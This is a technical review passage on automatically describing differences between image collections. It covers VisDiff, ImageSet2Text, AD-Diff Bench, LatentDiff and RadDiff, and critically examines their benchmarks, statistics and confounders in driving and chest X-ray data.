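The best-known use of VisDiff compares ImageNet with ImageNetV2. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a new test set built by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible, but classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it.

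Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff with ImageNetV2 as A and ImageNet as B. The top description was "photos taken from Instagram". They conjectured that ImageNetV2 has newer photographs, from years when Instagram was growing quickly, and that this might help explain the drop in accuracy.

The VisDiff researchers checked the metadata and reported that 72% of the ImageNetV2 images were uploaded between 2012 and 2013, and the other 28% between 2013 and 2014. The paper gives ImageNet's latest date as 2010 in one place and 2012 in another, but ImageNetV2 is newer either way. Comparisons within single classes were also consistent with this. VisDiff returned "Apps like Twitter and Whatsapp" for "hand-held computer" and "London 2012 Olympics" for "horizontal bar". The researchers looked at the pictures and confirmed that some showed the Olympics.

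The upload dates in the metadata support the claim about time, but they come from Flickr, so "photos taken from Instagram" is wrong about the source. CLIP's score supports only the claim that ImageNetV2 images resemble what CLIP associates with that phrase. People found the correct explanation by asking what the phrase might indicate and then looking for other evidence.

This evidence doesn't show that newer photographs caused the drop in accuracy, most of which earlier work had already attributed to a statistical bias. The builders of ImageNetV2 had tried to match ImageNet on selection frequency, a measure of image quality based on human judgments. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching procedure introduced the bias. After they remeasured the frequencies and corrected for it, only about 3.6 of the original 11.7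 percentage points remained unexplained. Changes in what people photographed may account for some of the rest.

For several classes, VisDiff found more people in the ImageNetV2 images. It also found that two standard classifiers made more errors on images of people interacting with objects. Dunlap and colleagues checked this second result with an object detector. ResNet-50, one of the two classifiers, was right on 67.2% of images with people and 70.0% of those without. As a rough estimate, if people appeared in an additional 20% of the ImageNetV2 images, this gap would lower overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

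VisDiff's descriptions of how two image generators differ could be checked by measuring the pictures directly, unlike the Instagram finding. VisDiff reported that Stable Diffusion 2 produced more vivid colours and more pictures in frames than version 1. Dunlap and colleagues ranked the proposed descriptions again on images made with a different set of prompts, and the AUROCs hardly changed. They then measured both properties without CLIP. Average colour saturation on the new prompts was 98.0 for version 2 and 93.5 for version 1. Long straight white lines, a sign of a border, appeared in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's.

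### Describing each collection before comparing them

VisDiff's proposer works from 40 short captions at a time. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) instead builds up a description of each whole collection by repeating the following cycle.

1. Draw ten random images. A language model writes a question about one aspect of them, such as the colours in a desert landscape, and answers it for each image.
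2. Summarise the ten answers as one claim with three parts, such as "desert, colour, golden yellow".
3. Look up more general versions of the claim, such as "warm colour", in WordNet, a database of words arranged by meaning.
4. Use CLIP to check the claims on every image, starting with the most general. CLIP compares each image with phrases that support the claim and phrases that contradict it.
5. Keep the most specific claim that holds for at least 80% of the images, add it to a graph of facts about the collection, and choose the next question from there.

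Comparing each image with both kinds of phrase is sensible, because cosine similarity alone does not show whether a phrase is true. But some of the contradicting phrases come from neighbouring WordNet entries, which Riccio and colleagues admit do not always exclude each other.

Giving VisDiff's proposer the graphs of both collections instead of the captions raised Acc@1 on the hard pairs from 0.61 to 0.66 and Acc@5 from 0.80 to 0.82. On the easy and medium pairs, the gains were between zero and 0.03.

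The improvement is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A gain of 0.05 on 50 pairs amounts to two and a half pairs, and VisDiff scored 0.63 instead of 0.61 on the same pairs in another experiment by Dunlap and colleagues. Riccio and colleagues also chose the final version of their system partly by its score on 15 pairs from the same benchmark.

The benefit of the longer process is clearer in other tests. On groups of images that shared a caption, a language-model judge gave ImageSet2Text's captions an average score of 0.345. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.284 when it captioned a single random image from each group, and only 0.103 when it decoded the average embedding of the whole group. So averaging embeddings can lose a lot of information even without any subtraction.

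In one study, 198 participants rated the descriptions 4.29 out of 5 for clarity but 3.76 for accuracy. Each participant saw only 16 images from a collection, so these ratings measure how well a description fits a sample.

The 80% rule suits a summary of one collection better than a comparison of two. Suppose fog appears in 60% of the new traffic images and 5% of the old ones. An engineer would want to know this, but if CLIP classifies the images correctly, "fog" fails the 80% check in both collections and appears in neither graph. VisDiff's original proposer would probably receive about 12 foggy pictures among its 20 from the new collection and one among its 20 from the old, which is enough for it to suggest "fog" if the captions mention it. Dunlap and colleagues tested a similar case by swapping images between the hard collections. With about 30% of the images in the wrong collection, Acc@1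 fell only from 0.63 to 0.49.

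## Finding differences that affect few images

In most VisDiffBench pairs, nearly every picture in a collection shows the difference, but pictures collected in practice are seldom so uniform. If farmers near the traffic camera start driving horse-drawn carts to market, perhaps one new image in a thousand will contain a cart, and the classifier will get it wrong. Ambulances are even rarer in nuImages, a set of driving images with labelled objects, where they make up only 42 of the 784,444 vehicle annotations, or about one in 18,700. Two studies from 2026 tested how well automatic descriptions find differences that affect only a small share of the images.

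### Object crops from driving data

AD-Diff Bench (September 2026) applies set difference captioning to driving. Each image is a crop around one object, such as a car or a pedestrian. Cropping removes most of the scene, so a description like "wearing a work vest" has to be about the object, and an engineer can trace it back to particular crops. But cropping also removes most differences in the surroundings, such as the layout of the road.

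The benchmark has three parts. The researchers gathered the first through web searches, the second by filtering driving datasets using the datasets' human annotations, and the third by searching driving datasets with CLIP. They then tested VisDiff's two-stage design with newer open-weight models. Qwen3-VL proposed the differences, again from three rounds of 20 random images per collection, and SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP, ranked them.

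The proposer works from the crops, their captions or subtracted embeddings. The researchers also tried a one-pass method, in which Qwen3-VL receives 100 crops from each collection and returns a ranked list without a separate ranker. Each table cell gives Acc@1, then Acc@5.

| Method | Web search | Annotations | CLIP search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, from images | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.80 |
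| Two-stage, from captions | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.81 |
| Two-stage, subtracted embeddings | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.55 |
| One pass, from images | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.62 |

Giving the images directly to the VLM now works about as well as captioning them first. Dunlap and colleagues attributed lost detail to putting 40 images in one grid, but current VLMs accept many separate images, so an engineer can skip the captions. The small gaps between the first two rows mean little, because the language model that scored the answers matched a human's score on only 80.3% of the more than 1,000 descriptions checked.

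Subtracting embeddings remains weak, as one would expect when most differences replace one thing with another.

The two parts made from driving data are harder than the web images. Many crops are small, noisy, blurred or dark, and the VLM may have had less training on such pictures. Some annotated differences, such as "parked car" versus "car stopped with driver inside", are difficult even for people.

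### Making a difference rarer

To test sparse differences, the AD-Diff researchers add images from a third set to both collections. Concentration is the share of original images that remains. With n<sub>S</sub> original images and n<sub>D</sub> added ones, it is

$$c=\frac{n_S}{n_S+n_D}$$

Suppose one collection has 100 crops of ambulances and the other has 100 crops of delivery vans. If we add 1,900 crops of ordinary cars to each, the difference between ambulances and vans applies to only one crop in twenty, a concentration of 0.05.

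The researchers ran this test on the pairs from the annotated part that had enough extra images to lower the concentration below 0.001. Accuracy held steady down to a concentration of about 0.5 and then fell quickly. No method was reliable at very low concentrations.

The one-pass method declined fastest, although it receives 100 crops from each collection and the two-stage methods receive 60. The researchers attribute the slower decline of the two-stage methods to the ranker, which can add up weak evidence from all the crops. That is probably part of the reason, but the VLM may also find it harder to compare 200 crops in one prompt than 40.

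Dunlap and colleagues instead varied purity, by swapping images between collections. At a purity of 0.4, 30% of the images are in the wrong collection. At zero, half of them are, so there is no difference to find. The AD-Diff researchers found that purity affected the two-stage methods much as concentration did, with accuracy fairly stable down to 0.5.

At zero purity, however, the one-pass method still gave the original difference in 35% of cases. The VLM apparently detected two kinds of image and wrongly attributed one kind to each collection. The researchers rightly count these answers as false positives, since the two collections are statistically identical at zero purity. Such an answer could send an engineer looking for a change that never happened. An engineer can check for this by splitting one collection at random and running the same system on the two halves.

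### Why rare differences get lost

Two short calculations help explain the drop at low concentration. The first is about the proposer. If a share c of the target images shows something new, each randomly drawn image misses it with probability 1 − c. For a large collection, the chance that 60 sampled images include at least one case is therefore

$$1-(1-c)^{60}$$

The second is about the ranker. Take a correct description and suppose that it works perfectly: every target image with the new property scores above every reference image, and the other target images are indistinguishable from the reference images. With probability c, a random target image has the property and outscores a random reference image. Otherwise the result is a coin toss, so

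$$\text{AUROC}=c\cdot 1+(1-c)\cdot\tfrac12=0.5+\frac{c}{2}$$

| Share of target images with the property | Chance of a case among 60 samples | AUROC of a perfect description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.525 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 6% | 0.5005 |
| 42 in 784,444 | 0.3% | 0.50003 |

At a share of 0.05, the proposer will probably receive an example, but it may not treat one odd picture among 20 as a difference between the collections. If it needs two examples in the same round, the chance of getting them in at least one of the three rounds is only 60%. Even if it proposes the right description, the ranker will place that description below any common but trivial difference that has an AUROC of, say, 0.56.

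Larger samples can solve the first problem, but rare differences require many images. If a difference affects 0.1% of images, the proposer needs about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For the ambulances, it needs about 56,000.

More images also help the ranker, but the number required grows even faster as the share of affected images shrinks. When two collections of n images each do not differ, the AUROC of a description varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√(6n), which is 0.041 for 100 images and 0.004 for 10,000. For a perfect description's AUROC to be two standard deviations above 0.5, each collection must have about 27,000 images if the share is 0.01 and 2.7 million if it is 0.001.

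This second limit arises because AUROC averages over all pairs of images. The top of the ranking contains much clearer evidence. Suppose ten of 10,000 new images show a cart, and all ten score higher than every one of the 10,000 old images. If the other new images score about the same as the old ones, the AUROC is 0.5005, which is too close to 0.5 to notice. But the first ten places all go to new images, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times.

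### Pedestrians in Singapore and Boston

A real difference between two sets of images can have an AUROC close to 0.5 if it affects few images. AD-Diff compared crops of pedestrians in nuImages from Queenstown in Singapore and Seaport in Boston. A company might want such a comparison before expanding a vehicle fleet from one city to the other. Leading descriptions of what was more common in Singapore, such as "people wearing work vests", had AUROCs near 0.54.

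The formula above extends to properties that occur in both collections. If a share a of the target images and a share b of the reference images have the property, and the ranker separates them perfectly, the AUROC is 0.5 + (a − b)/2. A score of 0.54 corresponds to a gap of eight percentage points, for example if 10% of the pedestrians in Singapore and 2% of those in Boston wore work vests. With an imperfect ranker, the true gap would have to be larger to produce the same score. On collections of 100 images, a score of 0.54 could easily occur by chance. On many thousands of crops, it would be strong evidence that the share of vests differs, provided the ranker is responding to the vests and not to something else that differs between the cities.

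Nobody had labelled the differences beforehand, so the researchers checked the eight highest-ranked descriptions against nuImages annotations and outside sources. They considered all eight valid, but the outside evidence is weaker than the annotations. For example, Singapore averages 27.8 °C and Boston 11.0 °C, which makes "people wearing t-shirts" a plausible difference. It does not show that the Singapore crops contain more t-shirts, because there might be no difference if the Boston vehicles had recorded in July.

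Five of the eight descriptions were about construction work, so the list contains fewer separate findings than it seems to. The findings are still useful, because an engineer could check whether the perception system detects construction workers reliably and whether building sites bring other hazards. But those checks would cover only the differences the method found. The method would almost certainly have missed a difference as rare as the ambulances, and nothing in the output would have indicated the omission.

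### Comparing features instead of captions

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, May 2026) replaces both the random sample and the AUROC ranking. It has two branches that use the same CLIP embeddings. The first compares the activations of SAE features.

1. Embed every image in both collections with CLIP, and use a ready-made SAE to turn each embedding into a list of features.
2. Keep the half of the features whose activating images are most alike. Drop the 10% that are most active across both collections, since these usually stand for what the collections share.
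3. For each remaining feature, make one histogram of its activations in collection A and another for collection B. Measure how far apart the two histograms are.
4. Compare the average activations to see which collection has more of the feature.
5. Report the five features with the largest distances on each side. Name each one with the five closest words from a list of 20,000 common English words.

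The distance in step 3 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With π<sup>A</sup> and π<sup>B</sup> for the two histograms and η for their average, it is

$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^A\Vert\eta)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^B\Vert\eta)$$

where D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the average histogram fits each of the two originals. The result is zero if the histograms are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, one if they do not overlap.

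An invented example shows why this suits rare differences better than AUROC does. Each feature is simply on or off.

| Feature | On in A | On in B | AUROC | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surfboard | 5% | 0% | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| grass | 50% | 45% | 0.525 | 0.002 |

Both features differ in frequency by five percentage points between the collections, so they have the same AUROC. The divergence is about 14 times as large for the surfboard, because a feature that never occurs in one collection is much better evidence of where an image came from. So LatentDiff would rank the surfboard well above the grass.

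Like SAID, this branch can only report things that its SAE has a feature for. Its word list, which contains only single words, limits it further.

### Captioning only the most distinctive images

The second branch looks for images that are much more typical of one collection than of the other. For an image with embedding h, it estimates the density ratio

$$r(h)=\frac{p_A(h)}{p_B(h)}$$

where p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> describe how densely each collection occupies that part of the embedding space. Estimating the two densities separately would be difficult, so Flora and colleagues train a small classifier to guess which collection an embedding came from. If the collections are equally large and the classifier gives A a probability of p, the ratio is p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.95 therefore means that such an image is 19 times as common in A.

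BLIP-2 captions the ten images with the highest ratios and the ten with the lowest, and GPT-5-mini describes how the two groups of captions differ. Because the description is based on captions, this branch can name things the SAE has no feature for.

If one image in a thousand shows a cart, a random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including one. But if the classifier learns that carts occur only in A, it can put several of them in the top ten. Flora and colleagues found that results were already stable with three to five images from each side.

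The classifier can also learn irrelevant differences. A watermark or compression setting that occurs only in A would push images to the top as effectively as a cart would. The procedure, as described, also ranks the same images that the classifier trained on, so some may score highly only because the classifier has memorised them. Selecting from images held out of training would reduce that risk. Flora's team also reports no test like the one at zero purity, which would show what their system describes when there is no difference to find.

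### Results on Noisy-Diff

To build their Noisy-Diff benchmark, Flora and colleagues start with all COCO images that contain one kind of object, such as a dog. They divide the ordinary dog pictures between two collections, then add pictures of dogs with surfboards to one and pictures of dogs with motorcycles to the other. They leave out pictures with both. The system must name what each collection contains that the other lacks.

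The added pictures make up about 5% to 50% of a collection, so in many of the pairs the difference is not especially sparse. In AD-Diff's dilution test, accuracy only began to fall at around 50%.

The score is the cosine similarity between the true label and the best of the system's top proposals, measured in a separate text embedding space. The table covers 15 pairs for each of six kinds of object.

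| Method | Average text similarity |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.298 |
| GSCLIP, choosing from the 20,000 words | 0.47 |
| LatentDiff, five SAE features | 0.548 |
| LatentDiff, five descriptions from the density-ratio branch | 0.615 |
| LatentDiff, three SAE features and two descriptions | 0.678 |

The two branches evidently find different things, since every mixture of them beat either branch alone. Flora and colleagues picked the best mixture on the test pairs themselves, but two features and three descriptions scored equally well, at 0.674, without depending on that choice. It is less clear which branch is stronger. The main text reports 0.468 for the density-ratio branch and describes it as weaker than the SAE branch, while the appendix reports the figures in the table. The lower figure may be based on fewer descriptions per pair.

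The large lead over VisDiff seems to come from the sparse setting, where few images show the difference. On VisDiffBench's own pairs, where nearly every image shows it, the SAE branch scored 0.82 against VisDiff's 0.70 on easy pairs, but only 0.66 against 0.65 on medium pairs and 0.55 against 0.52 on hard pairs.

Flora and colleagues also argue that rarity hurts VisDiff but not LatentDiff. The claim is well supported for LatentDiff's SAE branch, where the correlation between rarity and score over all 1,826 possible pairs stayed between −0.07 and 0.13 for every kind of object. The evidence about VisDiff is weaker. Its correlation averaged −0.23, but with only 15 pairs per object, even the strongest value, −0.49, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. For televisions, the correlation was positive. The sampling calculation gives an independent reason to believe that rarity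 hurts VisDiff, at least for differences that affect well below 5% of images.

In this comparison, VisDiff took 5.4 hours and LatentDiff 0.96 hours on equivalent hardware, including the time to compute the embeddings. Flora and colleagues expect the gap to widen with larger collections because VisDiff's running time grows quickly. This expectation is hard to reconcile with VisDiff's design, in which only the sampled images need captions and CLIP encodes each remaining image once. LatentDiff's practical advantage is that an engineer can store the embeddings and reuse them for the next comparison.

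### A million images

For a larger test, Flora and colleagues divided ImageNet's training set into halves of about 650,000 images and removed a different group of related classes from each. The groups came from WordNet's hierarchy and had broad labels such as "Building". Each contained between 6,500 and 30,000 images, or roughly 1% to 5% of a half. The paper's abstract mentions differences that affect less than 1% of the images, but the smallest stated group is about 1% of a half.

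Embedding the images took about ten hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, with code not optimised for speed. Each comparison then took a few minutes. The average text similarity was 0.41, and it changed little as the collections grew from 200,000 images to a million.

That stability is a weaker result than it sounds, because the task does not get harder with size alone. If a missing group makes up 2% of the images, a larger collection contains more examples of it. A harder test would keep the number of missing images fixed as the collections grew. There is also no VisDiff score for ImageNet, so the test shows that LatentDiff can process a million images but not that it describes them better than VisDiff would.

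Flora and colleagues describe the scale as far beyond earlier work on comparing datasets, but *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) had already used SAE features to compare image datasets totalling more than 30 million images. It grouped the features into 100 topics and found, for example, that one dataset had many urban scenes and two had many musical performances. Topics this broad suit an overview of a dataset but would be little help in finding 42 ambulances.

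### Is "Armor" a usable answer?

The ImageNet examples that Flora and colleagues present as successes include "Builder" for a missing group called "Building", "Apartment" for "Establishment" and "Armor" for "Protective Cover".

"Apartment" could at least lead someone to look at buildings. "Builder" is worse, because an engineer would look for people on construction sites. The two words are close in a text embedding space because their meanings are related, even though they name different things.

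"Armor" is a better description than "Protective Cover" if the missing group is mostly breastplates and shields, since few people would call anything in a picture a "Protective Cover", but it is misleading if the group is mostly window blinds and tarpaulins. The similarity score is the same in both cases because it compares two pieces of text and doesn't use the images.

A good answer can also get a low score. In one pair, one set of dog pictures included horses and the other included computers. LatentDiff's output was "Pasture", which got a similarity score of only 0.58. Horses often stand in pastures, so an engineer could have worked out the true difference from that word. Flora and colleagues conclude from cases like this that their scores are conservative, but the "Builder" example suggests that the scores can also be too generous.

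The score may also favour LatentDiff's format. COCO's labels and the names of SAE features are mostly single words, whereas VisDiff writes phrases. A phrase such as "dogs near water with surfboards" contains the right answer but may be less similar to "surfboard" than another single word is. Also, five features with five words each give up to 25 words, and the best match among 25 will be fairly close to many labels by luck. Flora and colleagues give no score for randomly chosen words, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.548 is due to luck.

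The exact-match rates are easier to interpret than the average similarity scores. On the COCO pairs, LatentDiff's first answer matched the true label in 7.8% of cases, and at least one of its first five answers matched in 23.9%. Accepting synonyms raised the second figure only to 24.4%. GSCLIP's first five answers included the true label in 12.2% of cases, about half LatentDiff's rate, although its average similarity was not much lower.

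If these exact matches belong to the SAE branch, each has a similarity of 1 and the overall average is 0.548, so the other 76% of answers must average about 0.41. That is also the average for the ImageNet test. Some of those answers will be as helpful as "Pasture" and others as unhelpful as "Builder", and only someone who looks at the images can tell which are which.

The density-ratio branch makes that easier because it has already selected the ten most distinctive images on each side. An engineer given the word "Armor" alongside ten pictures of window blinds would see the mistake at once.

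## Comparing sets of X-ray images

Anyone can see that "Armor" is the wrong word for ten pictures of window blinds, but most engineers could not make the same check on chest X-rays, which look much alike to a layperson and may show a disease only as a faint white patch. General image-text models also do badly on chest X-rays. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore rebuilt VisDiff with medical models in *RadDiff*. Given two groups of chest X-rays, A and B, RadDiff lists findings that are more common in A.

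### Building RadDiffBench

To test the system, Shen and colleagues built RadDiffBench from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them.

1. GPT-4o read sample reports and proposed 150 contrasts, such as "moderate right pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". A pleural effusion is fluid around a lung.
2. Radiologists judged which contrasts were clinically useful and how difficult they were. This left 57 pairs: 23 easy, 21 medium and 13 hard.
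3. For each pair, a keyword search found relevant reports, and GPT-4o-mini sorted them into A, B or neither. Each X-ray went into the same group as its report.

The paper gives an average of 614 images per pair in one place and about 600 per group in another.

Shen and colleagues sorted the reports because no reliable classifier can search X-rays for arbitrary findings. They say that radiologists found the sorting nearly perfect, but give no figure. A report can contain information that the image lacks. For example, one hard pair contrasts stable with worsening consolidation, lung tissue that looks white because it has filled with fluid or other material. A radiologist can only call it "worsening" by comparing the X-ray with an earlier one. RadDiff does not receive the earlier X-ray, so the images it compares may not show this difference.

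### What RadDiff changes in VisDiff

RadDiff works as follows.

1. Draw 20 random X-rays from each group.
2. Have CheXagent, a VLM for chest X-rays, write a report on each one.
3. Give the reports and the images, arranged in grids, to GPT-4.1-nano, a small general model. It lists five to ten findings that A has more of.
4. Score each candidate on all the images with CheXzero, a medical version of CLIP.
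5. Return the best five or ten candidates to GPT-4.1-nano with their scores, and ask for a better list. Do two or three rounds in all.
6. Between rounds, have the model mark a rectangle for each leading candidate, where the difference should be easiest to see. Crop these areas and include them in the next round.

VisDiff has only the first four steps, uses general models, and doesn't use images in step 3. RadDiff's medical knowledge comes mostly from its two specialised models, CheXagent and CheXzero. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024) describes training CheXagent on 8.5 million combinations of images, instructions and answers from 32 public datasets. Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, trained CheXzero to match X-rays with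 their reports. On five common findings, CheXzero's overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of three radiologists.

With v(x, c) for the cosine similarity between image x and candidate c, the paper defines the ranking score as

$$s_c=\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\,v(x,c)-\mathbb{E}_{x\in B}\,v(x,c)$$

which is the average similarity in A minus the average in B. The published scores are probably something else. They run from 0.68 to 0.85, whereas a gap between two average similarities would normally be far smaller. They look like AUROCs, which is what VisDiff uses.

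### Results, part by part

The table adds the parts one at a time. Acc@N is the best score among all of a system's candidates, however low they rank.

| System | Acc@1 | Acc@5 | Acc@N | Acc@1, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.289 | 0 |
| + CheXagent's reports | 0.096 | 0.307 | 0.781 | 0.077 |
| + CheXzero as ranker | 0.289 | 0.579 | 0.781 | 0.077 |
| + medical prompts | 0.298 | 0.623 | 0.842 | 0.077 |
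| + images for the proposer | 0.333 | 0.632 | 0.868 | 0 |
| + refinement, top five returned | 0.439 | 0.693 | 0.895 | 0.154 |
| + refinement, top ten returned | 0.456 | 0.658 | 0.860 | 0.192 |
| Full RadDiff, with cropping | 0.474 | 0.675 | 0.904 | 0.231 |

Each pair is worth 0.018, so VisDiff's score is equivalent to one correct first answer and RadDiff's to 27. The new ranker accounts for 11 of the 26 additional pairs. It left Acc@N unchanged because a ranker only orders the answers that the proposer writes. With CheXagent's reports, the proposer was already producing a right or partly right answer for most pairs, but general CLIP could not rank it first.

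Refinement added six or seven pairs. The medical prompts added half a pair, and cropping added one pair over the better refinement setting, so it is hard to accept Shen and colleagues' claim that every part contributes substantially. Cropping also lowered Acc@1 on the medium pairs from 0.571 to 0.476.

The ranker's large contribution may partly reflect overlap between its training data and the benchmark. Tiu and colleagues trained CheXzero on 377,110 images from MIMIC-CXR, which probably included most of the benchmark's X-rays, along with the reports that determined their groups. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) used only MIMIC-CXR's official test images to reduce the risk of such overlap. Shen and colleagues mention no such restriction, and they did not test RadDiff's accuracy on X-rays from another hospital.

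The grading is also less independent than VisDiff's, because GPT-4.1-nano both proposes the differences and scores them against the reference. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models grade much as people do, but VisDiff used GPT-4 as its judge, and the weaker GPT-3.5 agreed with people less closely.

RadDiff did somewhat better when it received the radiologists' real reports instead of CheXagent's, with Acc@1 rising from 0.474 to 0.509. Shen and colleagues conclude that CheXagent's reports are good enough for this task. On the 13 hard pairs, though, Acc@1 rose from 0.231 to 0.423 and Acc@5 from 0.308 to 0.654. This is a small sample, and the test was easier with the real reports because they had been used to define the groups. Still, the gap suggests that CheXagent misses many of the subtle findings.

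### One pair from the benchmark

In one of the medium pairs, the X-rays in group A show dense consolidation in the upper lobe of the right lung, and those in group B show none. An "opacity" is any area that looks whiter than it should. After the first round, RadDiff ranked these answers highest.

| Rank | Answer | Score | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More extensive opacities in both lungs | 0.786 | Wrong location, less specific finding |
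| 2 | More widespread opacities, suggesting pneumonia in several places or fluid in the lungs | 0.766 | Wrong extent |
| 3 | More reports of extensive opacities in both lungs | 0.749 | Repeats the first answer |
| 4 | More opacities in both lungs | 0.702 | Repeats the first answer |
| 5 | Large pleural effusions | 0.680 | Different finding |

The third answer is about reports, a mistake that VisDiff also made when it described its captions instead of the pictures.

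After refinement and cropping, the first answer was that group A had large consolidations in both lungs. This was an improvement because consolidation is the right finding, but the location was still wrong. Shen and colleagues call the refined answers more anatomically specific, although none of the answers they list mentions the right lung or an upper lobe.

The ranking method helps explain why this error wasn't filtered out. If the lungs in group B are mostly clear, any phrase about white areas will fit A better than B. "Opacities in both lungs" can then score well even if the word "both" has no effect on CheXzero's score. A better test would compare these X-rays with others that show consolidation elsewhere, so that the groups differ only in its location.

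The fifth answer may be true, since patients with a dense consolidation may well have more effusions too. But as in VisDiffBench, only the reference difference counts.

### Comparisons between patient groups

Shen and colleagues also applied RadDiff to three questions with no reference answer.

The researchers first compared pneumonia patients who died in hospital with patients who survived or died at least a year later, matching the groups by age and gender. RadDiff found more extensive opacities and effusions, and more tubes and catheters, among those who died in hospital. For deaths within 30 or 90 days, the differences had less to do with tubes and more to do with the state of the lungs.

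The second comparison was between COVID-19 patients over 60 and patients aged 40 or under. The older group had more signs of overinflated, emphysema-like lungs, and the younger group had more acute opacities and more normal heart outlines. These differences remained when the researchers swapped A and B. But emphysema is more common in older people in general. Without a comparison of older and younger patients who did not have COVID-19, we can learn little from this result about how age changes the disease.

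For the third, the researchers trained a classifier to predict a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, with about 75% accuracy. They then ran RadDiff on the images that the classifier had labelled "White" or "Asian" with a probability above 0.95. RadDiff's answers for the White group included the position of catheters and breathing tubes, while seven of its top ten answers for the Asian group were about normal findings. Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on differences in procedure rather than anatomy, and that it underdiagnoses Asian patients.

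Neither conclusion follows from the descriptions. RadDiff describes the images the classifier chose, which doesn't show what the classifier used to choose them. Covering the catheters and rerunning the classifier would have directly tested whether it relied on them. The classifier also predicts race, not disease, so it cannot underdiagnose anyone.

Other work better supports the idea that procedure matters. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), which Shen and colleagues rely on, links race prediction to how the images were taken. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that diagnostic labels alone predicted race much worse than the X-rays did, so differences in disease are unlikely to be the main cue.

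RadDiff's full lists for this comparison also contradict each other. They list large effusions on the right side as more common in the White group and, lower down, as more common in the Asian group. They do the same for small effusions on both sides. The paper reports no significance test that would show which entries to discard.

The models inside RadDiff may add bias. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that CheXzero wrongly judged female patients, Black patients and those aged 18 to 40 to be healthy more often than other patients. A ranker with this bias could favour "normal" as a description of the younger COVID-19 patients even if their X-rays were no more normal. The bias could also partly explain why RadDiff found more abnormalities in White patients than in Black patients in another comparison.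 Shen and colleagues could have checked both results by counting the findings in the radiologists' reports.

The paper devotes one sentence to expert checks, stating that radiologists verified the findings and considered them meaningful and clinically consistent. It does not report how many radiologists took part, what they looked at, or how many findings they rejected. Agreement with what doctors already expect is also weak evidence here, because a language model can produce plausible medical statements without any images.

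### Disease, equipment, positioning and hospital

Two groups of X-rays can differ because the patients have different diseases, or because of how and where they were treated and imaged. These are different problems for a monitored model, and RadDiff can only partly separate them.

Equipment is the easiest confounder to name because tubes and wires are visible. Seven of the 23 easy benchmark pairs are about tubes or catheters. The pneumonia patients who died had more tubes and sicker lungs, but RadDiff listed both differences without showing whether one explained the other. The researchers could have tested this by comparing only patients without tubes.

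The ranker may also confuse a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, with the chest drain often used to treat it. Sourget and colleagues tested six medical CLIP models, including CheXzero, on pneumothorax images with and without drains. Five did better on the images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of precision and recall that adjusts for how common the condition is. The sixth performed close to chance on pneumothorax overall. So if group A has more drains, CheXzero may give "more pneumothorax" too high a score.

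Differences in positioning are harder to identify. Radiographers usually X-ray patients from back to front if they can stand, and from front to back if they are too ill to stand. The front-to-back view makes the heart look larger, so RadDiff could report "enlarged hearts" when only the position has changed. According to Tiu and colleagues, a version of CheXzero told the two directions apart with an AUROC of 0.799 using text prompts alone, so the ranker could probably support a description of positioning if given one. But RadDiff's cropping prompt asks for anatomy and disease and tells the model to eliminate artefacts. Only one benchmark pair is clearly about the type of view, and the RadDiff paper gives no separate score for it.

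RadDiffBench cannot test differences between hospitals, because every image in MIMIC-CXR comes from the same medical centre in Boston, as Yang and colleagues note. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that seemed to predict COVID-19 or pneumonia but had learned to recognise where the X-ray came from. The cues may be properties of the image processing that CheXagent is unlikely to mention in a report. An engineer would do better to start with the hospital, machine and view recorded in the image files, and to compare groups that match on all three before using RadDiff to look for differences in disease.

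### Deciding whether a classifier still applies

Suppose a hospital wants to use a pneumothorax classifier that another hospital developed, and runs RadDiff on the two sets of X-rays to see how its own patients differ. Suppose also that the classifier misses 10% of cases with a chest drain and 40% of those without, and that 80% of cases at the hospital that developed it have drains. At the hospital that wants to use it, where it would read X-rays in the emergency department before treatment, only 20% do.

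| Per 1,000 cases of pneumothorax | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, with a drain | 80 | 20 |
| Missed, without a drain | 80 | 320 |
| Missed in total | 160 | 340 |

"Fewer chest drains" would be a useful warning, but "fewer cases of pneumothorax" would suggest that the new patients are healthier, and the hospital might then use a classifier that misses twice as many cases. That false description is quite possible, given how CheXzero responds to drains. The opposite mistake could lead the hospital to reject a classifier that works, for example because RadDiff reported larger hearts after a change in positioning.

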